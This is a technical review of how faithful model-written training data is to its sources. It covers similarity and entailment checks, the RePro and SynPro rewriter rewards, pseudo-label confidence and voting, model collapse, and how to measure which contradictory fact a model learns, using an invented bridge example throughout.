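BERTScore is a common similarity measure. A model represents each token's meaning in context as a list of numbers, and a program finds the closest match in the other text for every token and averages the similarities. The average drops when a rewrite goes off topic, but one wrong fact barely changes it. Suppose a 100-token rewrite copies its source except that 1932 has become 1923. Even if the two years had a similarity of zero, the average would be about 0.99. In practice it would be higher, since both are years in the same place in the same sentence. Faithful paraphrases with new wording average around 0.75 in the systems described below, so they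 would score lower than the copy with the wrong year.

Matching names and numbers against the source takes little compute and catches this error, because 1923 does not appear there. But it misses the error in a rewrite that says the bridge opened in 1934 and the ferry closed in 1932, because both years are in the source. It also wrongly flags rewrites that use "the early 1930s" or "two years later". Programs that recognise names may ignore dates.

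An entailment model classifies whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Glazkova used one to train a text generator. The loss was 1 − Pr(T implies G) for a source T and a generated text G, so the generator learned to produce texts that followed from their sources. Glazkova then trained a classifier on the original news and checked how often it gave a generated text its source's label, true or fake. On LIAR, a dataset of political statements, the F1 score on this check rose from 58.3% to 71.4%. The final fake-news detector improved much less, from 63.0% to 64.3%. Some generated texts still reversed the meaning of their sources. Testing whether the source implies the generated text can also miss omissions, because a shorter text can follow from a longer one.

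The table shows what to expect from three of the checks on rewrites of the bridge passage, based on how each check works.

| Rewrite | BERTScore | Names and numbers | Entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening year becomes 1923 | Misses it | Catches it | Should catch it |
| The two years change places | Misses it | Misses it | Should catch it |
| Adds an invented engineer | Probably misses it | Catches it | Should catch it |
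| Leaves out the cost | Probably misses it | Catches it if it also looks for missing numbers | Misses it |
| "Opened in the early 1930s" | Passes it | False alarm | Should pass it |

A language model acting as judge could in principle catch all four faults, but it also draws on knowledge from outside the source. If a source wrongly gives a year as 1923 and the rewrite corrects it to 1932, a judge that learned the correct year in training may label the rewrite faithful. A judge may also make the same mistakes as the rewriter, especially if both are versions of the same model. It makes sense to run the name and number match first, then use an entailment model or judge on the remaining rewrites, and have a person read a sample of those that passed every check.

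### Training a rewriter to stay close to its source

Yu and Xiong (2026), in *RePro*, trained small models to rewrite low-quality web pages. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program scores each output and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. For a source x and a rewrite x′, the score is

r = 3[Q(x′) − Q(x)] + M + S + L

Q is a quality rating of up to 5 from a model called DataMan, based on criteria such as coherence and focus. The other three terms are the faithfulness rewards, each 1 or 0. M is 1 if the BERTScore is at least 0.65. S is 1 if the rewrite keeps the source's structure, such as its headings, according to a language model. L is 1 if the rewrite is at most 1.25 times as long as the source.

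None of these terms checks individual facts. If a rewrite raises the quality of a page about the bridge from 3 to 5 and passes the other tests, it scores 3 × 2 + 3 = 9. The same rewrite with the year changed to 1923 would almost certainly score 9 too. The reward discourages the model from drifting into another text, but not specifically from changing a digit.

Yu and Xiong checked the content separately by extracting key points from 30,000 web pages and counting how many the rewrites supported, omitted or contradicted. RePro's rewrites supported 95% of them. This is better evidence of faithfulness than a similarity score, but because the count starts from the source's key points, it misses anything the rewriter added, including invented details.

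The researchers then pretrained models on equal amounts of good web text and RePro's best rewrites. They averaged scores over 22 tests, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model with 400 million parameters, or weights, scored 0.217, up from 0.190 with web text alone, a relative gain of 14.5%. For a model with 2.8 billion parameters, the gain was 3.7%. When the researchers removed all three faithfulness rewards, the smaller model scored 0.195, slightly below the 0.198 it scored with rewrites from a model that was only prompted, not trained, to rewrite text.

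Their later system, SynPro, also turns documents into questions and answers and similar formats. In Yu and Xiong (2026), *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, the score has three parts:

r = Q + F + 3I

Q is again quality. F is faithfulness, either 1 or 0. To score 1, a paraphrase must pass all of RePro's tests of similarity, structure and length, and a reformatted text must satisfy a judge. I is influence, which measures how much the student's loss on the new text falls after the student trains on a separate reference set. It steers the rewriter towards material the student hasn't learned yet.

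The 57% figure comes from the judge's ratings of reformatted versions of 1,000 web pages. The base generator, a model with about a billion parameters and no special training for the task, produced faithful question-and-answer text 34.8% of the time. In 57.0% of cases the answer was wrong or unsupported, and in the rest the question was off topic. The rate applies only to reformatting, because Yu and Xiong measured the paraphrases by similarity. Allen-Zhu and Li had suggested using small models for rewriting because a rewriter need not know the facts. It must still preserve them accurately, which the base generator usually failed to do.

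The next table shows the faithfulness ratings alongside the results of pretraining a 400-million-parameter student model on 0.8 billion tokens of human text plus SynPro's output. Accuracy is the average over nine tests.

| Training data for the student | Faithful reformatted texts | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Human text, repeated | – | 46.8% |
| Plus output of the untrained generator | 34.8% | 48.5% |
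| Plus SynPro without the faithfulness reward | 55.0% | 48.5% |
| Plus SynPro without the quality reward | – | 47.9% |
| Plus SynPro without the influence reward | – | 49.1% |
| Plus full SynPro | 96.1% | 50.3% |
| Far more human text, not repeated | – | 51.2% |

Full SynPro also improved larger students. It raised the accuracy of a student with 1.1 billion parameters from 51.7% to 55.8%, slightly above the 55.6% of a student trained on unrepeated human text.

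The 96.1% needs some caution because the judge that measured it had also supplied the reward, so the generator had trained to satisfy that judge. The judge was a small model trained on 10,000 labels written by a larger one, and it was 95% accurate. Its error rate is about as large as the 3.9% of texts it rejected, so the true rate of unfaithful text could be higher or lower. Yu and Xiong also used a separate program to compare the names in the reformatted texts with those in the sources. Recall of names was above 80% for 76% of SynPro's texts, against 62% of the base generator's. That confirms an improvement, but a much smaller one than the rise from 34.8% to 96.1%.

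### Faithfulness, quality and diversity

Students did worse without the faithfulness reward, but the experiments don't show that learning false facts was the reason. In RePro, Yu and Xiong removed the rewards for meaning, structure and length together, and the rewriter then produced text that also differed in format and length. In SynPro, removing the quality reward hurt the student more than removing the faithfulness reward did. Students also performed almost identically whether their text came from the untrained generator or the one trained without the faithfulness reward, although the generators' shares of faithful reformatted text differed by 20 percentage points.

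The breakdown by type of test also suggests that false facts did not cause the lower scores. Without SynPro's faithfulness reward, the student's average fell by 2.8 points on four commonsense tests. It fell by only 0.9 points on three school science tests, where wrong facts should matter most, and the student did slightly better without the reward on two of those three. But these are single runs, and the science questions do not cover the particular pages that SynPro rewrote, so the student could have learned many false details without losing marks.

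Some unfaithful text helps, because a strong model can add true facts that the source lacks. In the RePro experiments, Yu and Xiong also trained a student on question-and-answer text that a much larger model wrote without a faithfulness reward. This student scored lower overall than the one trained on RePro's text (0.208 against 0.217) but higher on world knowledge (0.230 against 0.212). They attribute much of the gain to facts that the larger model had already learned. Such facts may be welcome in a general-purpose student, but a developer who is teaching a model a company's manuals would probably not want them, since they may conflict with the manuals.

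Tang and colleagues found that rewrites from generators trained by reinforcement learning became too alike, so adding more of them gave diminishing returns. A strict similarity threshold could make this worse, since it rejects the rewrites whose wording differs most from the source. Allen-Zhu and Li's results suggest that this variety is the main reason to rewrite. Because variety also affects how much rewrites help, an experimenter who wants to isolate the harm from false facts has to keep the wording and format the same and change only the facts, as in the experiments described in later sections.

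### Large comparisons of rewritten data

Two larger studies compared many ways of making synthetic pretraining data. One of them, *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026), generated over a trillion tokens and used the results to build FinePhrase, an open collection of 486 billion tokens of rewritten web text. Its standard student model had 1.2 billion parameters and trained on equal parts web text and rewrites. Rewriting pages as tables, tutorials, FAQs and arithmetic problems produced better student models than the best ordinary web text did. A generator with about a billion parameters usually did as well as one with 27 billion.

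Niklaus and colleagues measured one kind of accuracy, whether the equations were correct, in 10,000 arithmetic problems from each of six small generators. SmolLM2 got 57.3% of its equations right and Qwen 3 got 78.9%. But student models trained on SmolLM2's text scored higher, averaging 16.6 on the researchers' benchmark scale across the four formats, compared with 14.5 for those trained on Qwen 3's. The researchers attribute this to the greater diversity of SmolLM2's text. Of Qwen 3's 10,000 problems, 7,619 began with the same ten characters, whereas SmolLM2 produced 1,897 different openings. SmolLM2's developers had also trained it on rewriting tasks, which may have helped.

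Wrong sums may still do harm. The benchmark average covers 12 tests, only one of which has arithmetic word problems. On that test, students did steadily better as the generator grew. With arithmetic problems from the Gemma 3 models, students scored 12.4 when the generator had 1 billion parameters, 13.5 with 4 billion, 14.0 with 12 billion and 14.3 with 27 billion. The overall average was highest with the 1-billion generator, so a developer who looked only at the average would miss this trend. Larger generators probably make fewer mistakes in their sums, though they may also write better explanations.

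The arithmetic check also tests only whether the calculation is correct, not whether the problem is faithful to its source. A problem about 200 lorries on the Tarnwick Bridge passes if the multiplication is right, even though the source doesn't mention lorries. The other checks covered format, repetition and overlap with benchmark questions. None compared a rewrite with its source page, so the study gives no estimate of how many false statements FinePhrase contains.

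Kang and colleagues trained over 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. When data was plentiful, models trained on a mixture of one-third paraphrased and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Synthetic textbooks alone were clearly worse than web text. Paraphrases from a 70-billion-parameter generator were no better than those from an 8-billion-parameter one, and sometimes worse.

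Kang and colleagues did not measure factual accuracy. They mention it only as an ethical concern, warning that errors in generated text could put misinformation into models. They measured loss on held-out text, which barely changes when a model gets one fact wrong. In the earlier example, unbalanced paraphrasing cut a student's probability for 1932 from 0.70 to 0.44. On a 100-token page with the right year, that raises the average loss by (ln 0.70 − ln 0.44)/100, or about 0.005. If the average loss is 3, the change is less than 0.2%. The curves they fitted to predict the loss of their longest training runs were off by 0.41% on average, so a student could switch to the wrong year without any visible effect on their results.

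## Checking pseudo-labels written by a model

Pseudo-labels are often harder to check than paraphrases. A checker can compare a paraphrase with the passage it came from, but developers use pseudo-labels where nobody has written down the right answer. Suppose a developer wants a model to read a web page about a bridge and give the year it opened. People have labelled 10,000 pages, with a few mistakes, and another 100,000 pages have no labels. The developer trains a model on the first group and has it label the second. A person could check any one label by reading the page, but checking all of them would take about as much work as labelling them by hand. The developer therefore relies on indirect signs of a good label, such as the model's confidence or whether it gives the same answer twice.

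### The self-training loop

Self-training repeats a short procedure:

1. Train a teacher on the human-labelled examples.
2. Have the teacher label the unlabelled examples.
3. Select the labels that seem most reliable, and discard or change the rest.
4. Train a student on the selected pseudo-labels and the human labels.
5. Make the student the new teacher and go back to step 2.

Developers vary each step. Some start every student from the same pretrained model, so that only the labels pass from one round to the next. Others keep training the same weights, so what the model learned in earlier rounds also carries over. In distillation, the teacher is a different, usually stronger model, and there is often only one round.

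### Confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency of a student model to learn its teacher's mistakes as if they were true. When the student becomes the next teacher, it repeats them, often with more confidence. In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) showed that an image classification network trained on its own predictions without safeguards overfitted to the wrong ones.

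The student's training loss is lowest when it repeats the label, even when the label is wrong. How much the student amplifies a mistake depends on how the developer turns the teacher's probabilities into labels. Suppose the teacher gives the wrong year, 1923, a probability of 0.55 and the correct year, 1932, a probability of 0.45. If the developer samples many labels from these probabilities, about 55% of them are 1923, and a student that matches these frequencies becomes as uncertain as its teacher. If the developer always takes the most probable label, every label is 1923, and the student learns to give the wrong year a probability near 1.

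Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, state the first case as a general result. For a model that gives answer y the probability p(y), training on exact samples of its own answers changes the weights, on average, in the direction

E[∇ log p(y)] = Σ p(y) · ∇p(y)/p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇1 = 0.

The average is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. So self-training doesn't have to make a model more certain, but common settings do. Sumit and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, answer 3,000 trivia questions and train on its own answers, for five rounds. Their standard set-up excluded the least likely tokens when sampling and trained on each answer twice. The entropy of the model's answers, a measure of how widely it spreads its probabilities, fell by 60% over four rounds. When they sampled from all tokens and trained on each answer once, entropy stayed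 flat, though they ran this version only once.

*Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) found that confirmation bias gets worse when there are fewer human labels, and that better pseudo-labels at the start of training improved the final result. Arazo and colleagues reduced the bias by putting a minimum number of human-labelled examples in every batch and by using mixup, which trains the network on blends of two images and their labels. The batch minimum works for text too.

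### What a confidence threshold leaves behind

The most common selection method keeps a label only if the teacher gave it a probability above some threshold. Suppose 2% of the 10,000 human labels are wrong and the teacher is 85% accurate on the 100,000 new pages. Suppose also that its labels for 60,000 of those pages pass the threshold, and that 95% of these are correct.

| Training examples | Number | Wrong | Share wrong |
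|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 10,000 | 200 | 2.0% |
| All pseudo-labels | 100,000 | 15,000 | 15.0% |
| Human labels and all pseudo-labels | 110,000 | 15,200 | 13.8% |
| Confident pseudo-labels | 60,000 | 3,000 | 5.0% |
| Human labels and confident pseudo-labels | 70,000 | 3,200 | 4.6% |

The threshold cuts the share of wrong labels by two-thirds, but it also discards 40,000 labels, of which 28,000 (70%) were correct. The pages with those correct labels are probably the harder ones, and the student could have learned a lot from them.

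The teacher was confident in the 3,000 mistakes that get through, and they may have a common cause. Suppose all 3,000 pages give the year construction began before the year of opening, and the teacher always picks the first year. If people labelled only 30 other pages of this kind, about 99% of the labels on such pages are wrong, even though the error rate of the whole mixture is 4.6%. Raising the threshold won't help if the teacher is as confident in these answers as in its correct ones. A student is also likely to learn a repeated mistake like this more readily than scattered ones, as the next section explains.

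A model's confidence can be much higher than its accuracy. Before self-training, the model that Sumit and colleagues used was 57% accurate on 600 multiple-choice questions, with an average confidence of 96%. It gave 283 of its answers a probability of at least 0.999999, yet 13% of its 120 most confident answers were wrong. After five rounds of self-training, 20% of the top 120 were wrong. A threshold that worked in the first round would have let through more errors in the last, even though overall accuracy had barely changed.

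Recalibration can correct a model's general level of confidence by dividing its scores by a single number. Sumit and colleagues found that they could choose this number without new labels, by restoring the average entropy of the calibrated starting model. A given threshold then means roughly the same thing from round to round, but recalibration does not generally rank confident mistakes below correct answers. Some methods adjust the threshold instead. According to *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026), FixMatch uses a fixed threshold, FlexMatch adapts it to each class, and FreeMatch adapts it to the model. *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels* (2026) does not use the model's own confidence and trains a separate classifier to tell correct reasoning from incorrect.

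To measure the accuracy of the confident labels, a developer has to test the teacher on human-labelled pages that it did not train on. If 500 of those pages pass the threshold and the teacher is right on 95% of them, the margin of error at 95% confidence is 1.9 percentage points. The 60,000 labels then contain between about 1,900 and 4,100 mistakes. Sorting the test pages by kind can also reveal a repeated error that the average hides. *ABC-Align* (2026) builds on a related technique, prediction-powered inference, which compares pseudo-labels with a small trusted set to estimate the labeller's bias and then corrects for it. If the teacher overestimates the share of pages about sport by five points, for example, the developer can subtract five points from the estimate, though the individual labels remain uncorrected.

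### Agreement between repeated runs

Another sign of a good label is that the teacher gives it in every run. The reasoning is that random errors rarely agree. A teacher that is guessing might answer 1922, 1923 and 1942 in three runs, and the disagreement shows that the label is doubtful.

In *Entailment as Robust Self-Learner*, Ge, Luo and colleagues (2023) ran a classifier seven times on each text, switching off a random tenth of its internal units each time so that the answers varied. They then removed the 20% most uncertain labels, judging a label uncertain if texts with similar internal representations had different labels, and gave each text the majority label among those that remained. In a task about whether a text answers a question, this raised label accuracy from 76.5% to 79.2%.

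That is a small gain for seven runs. If each run were right 76.5% of the time and the runs made mistakes independently, a majority vote would be right about 94% of the time. But repeated runs of one model share most of their mistakes, and voting can't remove shared mistakes.

Relabelling has the advantage of keeping every example. When Ge and colleagues only removed uncertain labels, the remaining labels were more accurate, but the students sometimes got worse. On classifying Amazon reviews, one model was 33% accurate before self-training, 37% after plain self-training, 27% after self-training with uncertain labels removed, and 44% when majority relabelling followed the removal. They suggest that a student trained only on confident examples overfits to them. These tests used 50 unlabelled examples per task and three runs, so the size of the differences is unreliable.

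A vote can also favour the wrong answer, and taking more samples then makes the false label more likely. For the teacher that gives 1923 a probability of 0.55 and 1932 a probability of 0.45, a majority of 15 samples is wrong 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 samples is wrong about 84% of the time. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the effect of training a model by rewarding answers that match the majority of its own samples. If the majority is wrong, training makes the wrong answer more common, which increases its majority in the next round. The paper reports that the share of questions with a wrong majority rose sharply with difficulty. Its remedy is to give more weight in the vote to answers that have passed a check with an outside tool.

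*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that is the model's most probable one and that it repeats, with the same meaning, in all 15 samples. Checking whether the samples agree cannot catch such an error. In a medical case study, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that more self-consistent models were also more vulnerable to clinician-validated mistakes, even after controlling for benchmark scores. Agreement is therefore weakest as a check on plausible mistakes that a model repeats, which a confidence threshold also misses.

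Results on training with agreed labels are mixed. *Efficient Learning for Product Attributes with Compact Multimodal Models* (2025) reports that a small model's accuracy fell after it was trained on the consensus of seven answers it had generated for each example. The paper suggests that the seven answers may have been nearly identical, so the consensus reflected the model's biases. *MILES* (2026) reports that agreed labels were more accurate than the full set on every benchmark tested. On a set of competition mathematics problems, leaving out the confidently wrong examples made no measurable difference. But that method learns from individual steps of reasoning, and a solution with a wrong final answer, unlike a false year for a bridge, can contain many correct steps.

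### Changing the order or weight of labels

Some methods reduce the influence of doubtful labels without deciding which are wrong. One starts with easy examples, on which the teacher makes fewer mistakes, and moves on to hard ones when the teacher has improved. Ke, Ji and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Curriculum-Based Self-Training Makes Better Few-Shot Learners for Data-to-Text Generation*, where the task is to write sentences from structured facts. They used 1% of the WebNLG dataset (about 340 human-written examples) and 375,408 sets of facts with no accompanying text.

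Their first round used only sets with one or two facts, the second added sets with three or four, and the third added the rest. They kept a generated text only if it mentioned every subject and object in its set and was in the more probable half. Each student started from the original pretrained model and trained on the pseudo-labelled texts first, then on the human-written ones. To add noise, they shuffled the facts that the student read and replaced words with synonyms. The synonyms sometimes made nonsense, as when a pudding "served" warm or cold became a dessert "acted" warm or cold.

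Annotators judged the texts that teachers wrote for 100 sets of facts in the last round, before any selection. They found hallucinated content, meaning facts not in the input, in 18.0% of texts from plain self-training, 17.7% with added noise, and 11.3% with both noise and the easy-to-hard order. The share of texts with missing facts hardly changed, at 19.7%, 19.3% and 19.0%. With only 100 sets, some of the difference in hallucinations could be chance. The final students improved on BLEU, which measures overlap with human reference texts. A model trained on the human examples alone scored 39.0, compared with 43.3 for plain self-training and 44.4 for the full method.

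The requirement to mention every subject and object catches omissions but not additions. A sentence that names the Tarnwick Bridge and its opening year would pass even if it also credited an invented engineer. The easy-to-hard order helps prevent additions because the teacher isn't given long inputs, where it is most likely to go wrong, while it is still untrained.

Developers can also multiply each example's loss by a weight, so that a doubtful label changes the student less. In the bridge example, a weight of 0.1 on all 100,000 pseudo-labels reduces the wrong labels' share of the total weight from 13.8% to 8.5% (1,700/20,000). Adding the confidence threshold reduces it to 3.1% (500/16,000). Down-weighting discards no examples, but the developer has to guess the right weight.

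Borra, Savelli and colleagues (2024), in *MALTO at SemEval-2024 Task 6*, found that it is easy to choose bad weights. They trained classifiers to detect hallucinations using 500 human-labelled examples, 500 rephrased copies and 30,000 pseudo-labels from a language model, weighted 1.01, 0.4 and 0.1 respectively. The F1 score was 0.618, almost the same as the 0.621 from human labels alone. Even at a weight of 0.1, the pseudo-labels had about six times the total weight of the human-labelled examples. Training on the pseudo-labels first, then the rephrased copies and finally the human labels raised F1 to 0.708. On a stronger starting model, this order raised F1 only from 0.714 to 0.732, and weighting lowered it to 0.615. Scores varied a lot between runs, especially with weighting, but Ke and colleagues also trained on human labels last and report that this worked better than mixing them with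 pseudo-labels.

### Human text with machine-written labels

A pseudo-label can be either the student's target text or its input. In the study by Ke and colleagues, the machine wrote the target text. In *Neural Data-to-Text Generation Based on Small Datasets*, van der Lee, Castro Ferreira and colleagues (2022) instead used a model to produce the input. The model extracted facts from human-written texts, such as weather reports and Wikipedia summaries, and the student learned to write each text from its extracted facts.

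They compared this with training on the original data alone and with augmentation that replaced words with similar ones. The augmentation could turn a question about this afternoon's weather in Preston into one about the evening air in Manchester, and change the facts to match. The four datasets covered restaurant descriptions, encyclopedic facts, English news and Dutch news. For each method, the researchers took the 15 texts in each dataset that human raters had scored lowest, and experts marked the faults. Each column below therefore covers 60 texts.

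| Fault | Original data only | Augmentation | Pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content not in the input | 29 | 32 | 28 |
| Missing information | 22 | 18 | 19 |
| Wrong references | 13 | 17 | 10 |
| Wrong connections between facts | 11 | 11 | 5 |
| Repetition | 17 | 20 | 1 |
| Other faults | 53 | 56 | 24 |
| Total | 145 | 154 | 87 |

Pseudo-labelling cut the total number of faults by 40%, mostly by improving the language. Factual faults (the first four rows) fell from 75 to 62, while the rest fell from 70 to 25. Hallucinated content hardly changed. The table covers only each method's worst texts, so it doesn't show how common the faults were overall. In a larger sample, raters scored the correctness of texts from the pseudo-labelled model at 5.56 out of 7 on average, against 4.46 for the original data and 4.47 for augmentation. Much of the improvement may come from new human-written sentences,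 which pseudo-labelling added to the training set and word replacement did not.

The restaurant descriptions were an exception. With pseudo-labels, unsupported content in the worst texts rose from 9 cases to 13 and missing information from 5 to 10. The model that extracted the facts had an F1 score of 85% on the dataset's test texts but only 57% on the texts it labelled. If the extracted facts leave out something that the sentence contains, the student learns to write things that are not in its input. The gap between 85% and 57% is a good reason to test a teacher on a sample of the texts it will label. In the encyclopedic dataset, however, pseudo-labelling did well on automatic measures of quality for texts about cities, even though the extraction model scored only 39% on those test texts.

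### Copied errors in machine translation

Older research on translation shows how a small fault in the teacher's data can spread through the text the teacher writes. *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2021) uses "hallucination" more narrowly than this report does, to mean a translation with little or no connection to its source. In one example, a model translated a German sentence about an unpleasant situation into an English sentence about a football player's victory.

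One study trained translation models on 160,000 German–English sentence pairs plus 21,000 deliberately mismatched pairs, about 12% of the total, arranged in four patterns. The most damaging pattern attached each of 21 target-language sentences to 1,000 unrelated source sentences. Another repeated 21 wrong pairs 1,000 times each. The models' scores on an ordinary test barely changed. For German to English, BLEU was 33.65 without the mismatches and 33.26 with the most damaging pattern.

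The researchers then used these models as teachers for distillation and back-translation. For distillation, the teacher retranslated the original 160,000 sources to make training data for a student. For back-translation, the teacher translated a million real English sentences into German to make new sentence pairs. A program estimated the number of hallucinations by counting translations that were among the 1% least similar to their sources and that also either contained repeated phrases or appeared for several different sources.

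The original sentence pairs contained an estimated 41 hallucinations. After distillation, there were 120 when the teacher was trained on clean data and 688 when its training data contained the most damaging pattern, in which many different sources share one wrong target. A teacher trained on this pattern learns to produce the wrong target for new sources too. Back-translation with the same pattern produced 7,280 hallucinations in a million sentences. The teacher that had learned 21 repeated wrong pairs produced only 12, because a wrong pair that always has the same source does little harm elsewhere.

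These counts are estimates, and even 7,280 is less than 1% of the sentences. Raunak and colleagues expected the errors to harm student models but did not train any on the output, so their study measures only how errors multiply in the data.

### A stronger teacher or the model itself

*Winning Big with Small Models* (Lewis, White and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a stronger teacher produces better labels and so a more accurate student, using questions about a Samsung television manual. GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3-8B each wrote 416 questions and answers from the same sections of the manual. GPT-4o then corrected both sets, and the researchers trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on each.

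Three annotators judged answers to 100 test questions. The untrained Llama gave 13 answers with information not in the manual. The version trained on GPT-4o's data gave 9, the same number as GPT-4o itself, and the self-trained version gave 7. Adding 100 examples in which the model declined to answer because it had the wrong section lowered this to 6. That version also gave significantly more good answers than the untrained model, 91 against 75. The differences in hallucinations are too small to show whether GPT-4o or Llama itself was the better teacher.

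The correction step probably mattered. In another part of the study, the researchers trained Llama on its own answers to questions written by people. Without corrections, the share of its claims that the manual supported fell from 0.908 to 0.880. With corrections by a larger Llama model, it fell further, to 0.820, and with corrections by GPT-4o it was 0.897. Self-training matched distillation only when a stronger model had checked the labels, so the comparison doesn't support training a small model on its unchecked answers. Lewis and colleagues suggest that models learn more safely from text already familiar to them. A later section on choosing training data discusses this idea.

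### Many rounds of training on model output

Model collapse is the gradual loss of information when each generation of a model trains on text written by the previous one. Rare content disappears first, and the output becomes narrower and eventually worse. The severity of collapse depends on the set-up. *Context Collapse* (2026) reviews theoretical work in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. It also reviews the objection that many catastrophic cases assume unrealistic conditions, such as replacing all human text in every generation. In practice, old human text stays available and people keep writing more.

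A few rounds of self-training may leave accuracy almost unchanged. Sumit and colleagues ran five rounds, and accuracy went from 57.3% to 56.7%. When they replaced half of each round's answers with human reference answers, accuracy was 56.9%. Their test used different questions from those in the training pool, so it could miss changes in particular facts that the model had written and learned.

Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, measured the loss of rare words over many generations. One experiment trained a very simple model, which predicts each word from the previous two, on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Another used OPT-125m, a small pretrained language model, on Wikipedia text. The table shows the share of the first generation's rare words that remained in the training text at the end.

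| Training text in each generation | Simple model, 12 generations | OPT-125m, 10 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Model output only | 20% | 59% |
| 10% new human text | 49% | 69% |
| 30% new human text | 75% | 81% |
| 50% new human text | 86% | 89% |
| All text from earlier generations kept | 100% | – |

OPT-125m kept more, it seems partly because every generation started from the same pretrained weights, which already encoded many rare words. Le could predict the simple model's losses almost exactly from chance alone, since a rare word can be missing from a limited sample and is then lost.

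Facts disappear for the same reason. Suppose one in 50,000 human-written sentences gives the Tarnwick Bridge's opening year, and each generation's training text includes 10,000 new human sentences. The chance that at least one of them mentions the year is 1 − (1 − 1/50,000)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰, or about 18%. For a fact that appears once in 1,000 sentences, it is practically 100%. Le combines this chance, φ, with two others. One is σ, the chance that model-written text passes the fact on correctly, and the other is u, the chance that the fact changes between generations. In the long run, the share of such facts that the models still know is

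q = φ / (1 − (1 − φ)σ(1 − u)).

If φ is 0.18, σ is 0.9 and no facts change, q is 69%. Tripling the human text raises φ to 0.45 and q to 89%. With no human text, q is zero, no matter how faithfully the models copy. If 5% of such facts change in each generation, as tolls and owners do, q falls from 69% to 60%, and the models give an outdated value for about another 8% of the facts. These estimates of q are optimistic because the formula assumes that a single mention is enough to teach a fact.

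Le tested the formula by training OPT-125m on 2,000 invented facts, some of which changed between generations. The faster the facts changed, the less accurate the model became and the more often it gave outdated answers. For facts of medium and low frequency, the formula predicted both rates to within three percentage points on average. Models that kept their weights between generations retained more when the facts stayed fixed but gave more outdated answers when the facts changed. Human text is useful to developers partly because it contains new information, which an archive of old text lacks.

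Selecting text that looks good can speed up the loss of rare words. When Le kept only the simple model's most probable output, judged against a held-back sample of human text, 2% of the rare words survived, compared with 20% when Le kept a random half. Selecting by the model's own probabilities did not speed up the loss in this experiment (24% survived), but it did in a small neural network. Such a filter is more likely to reject an unusual but true statement than a common mistake.

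Keeping all earlier text prevents words from disappearing, but it does not stop a false statement from spreading. In the earlier example, unbalanced paraphrasing left a corpus with 70 documents giving the true year, 1932, and 90 giving 1923. Suppose that in each round a developer trains a model on the whole corpus, has it write 160 more documents using its most probable answer, and adds them to the corpus. If the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the corpus, it writes 1923 every time. The true year's share falls from 44% to 22% after one round and to 15% after two, although all 70 correct documents are still there.

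Now suppose the developer also adds 160 new human-written documents in each round, 70% of them correct. The true year's share settles at 35%, so the model still answers 1923. The true year could regain a majority only if human-written documents made up more than 71% of the additions, because 0.7 × 0.71 is about 0.5. If the developer instead sampled answers according to the model's probabilities, even a small amount of human-written text in each round would gradually move the true year's share back towards 70%.

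## Testing which of two contradictory statements a model learns

Earlier sections assumed frequency matching, under which a model gives the Tarnwick Bridge's true opening year, 1932, a probability of 0.7 if 70 of 100 pages state it. A real model might give the true year 0.9, perhaps because the correct pages are better written, or only 0.5. Experiments can determine the actual probability, but the usual way of scoring them can make a model appear to strongly prefer the truth when it has no such preference.

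### Designing the test

The facts should be invented, because a pretrained model's training data already includes text about real bridges such as London Bridge, and its answers after further training would mix old knowledge with new. An experimenter can make up 1,000 bridges and write several documents about each, some giving one opening year and the rest another. This gives the experimenter control over how many documents contain each year and what else distinguishes them. To test the effect of wording, the two versions should differ only in their wording and the year. A coin toss should decide which year goes into which version, because a model may assign some years a higher probability than others even before training on these documents.

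The test also needs a control model trained on the same documents without the contradictions. Pham and colleagues wrote biographies of 2,000 invented people and gave 1,000 of them a second biography that named a different university or employer. They continued pretraining four models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, once on the full set and once, as a control, without the second biographies.

The control let the researchers isolate the effect of the conflict. In GPT-2 XL, which processes text in 48 successive layers, they read off a provisional prediction after each layer and measured its entropy, or uncertainty. Entropy fell together in both versions of the model until about layer 40. After that, it kept falling towards 0 in the control but rose towards 1 in the model with conflicting biographies. If the entropy is in bits, 1 is the value for an even split between two answers, so the model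 seems to have kept both answers rather than discarding one. The other three models behaved similarly.

### How paired accuracy misleads

Experimenters often score such tests by paired accuracy, the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the correct statement a higher probability than the false one. A score of 50% looks like chance, and 100% looks like always favoring the correct statement.

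Suppose half the documents about the bridge give the year as 1932 and the other half are split equally among 1922, 1923 and 1942. The table shows two models that could result.

| | Model that matches frequencies | Model that undercounts the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of 1932 (true) | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Probability of each false year | 0.167 | 0.20 |
| Comparisons won by 1932 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
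| Paired accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Share of the probability on 1932 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The first model has no preference, since half its training text was true and it gives the true year half the probability. The second gives the true year a smaller probability than its share of the training text. Both score 100% because the true year is compared with one false year at a time, and the remaining probability is split among all the false years.

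The remedy is to compare the correct answer with all the false ones together:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(false) over every false answer)

The neutral value is the correct statement's share of the corpus. This is 0.5 when the corpus is evenly split and 1/(K + 1) when it contains K false statements for every correct one. A model's share above this value means the model gives the truth more weight than expected from its frequency in the corpus.

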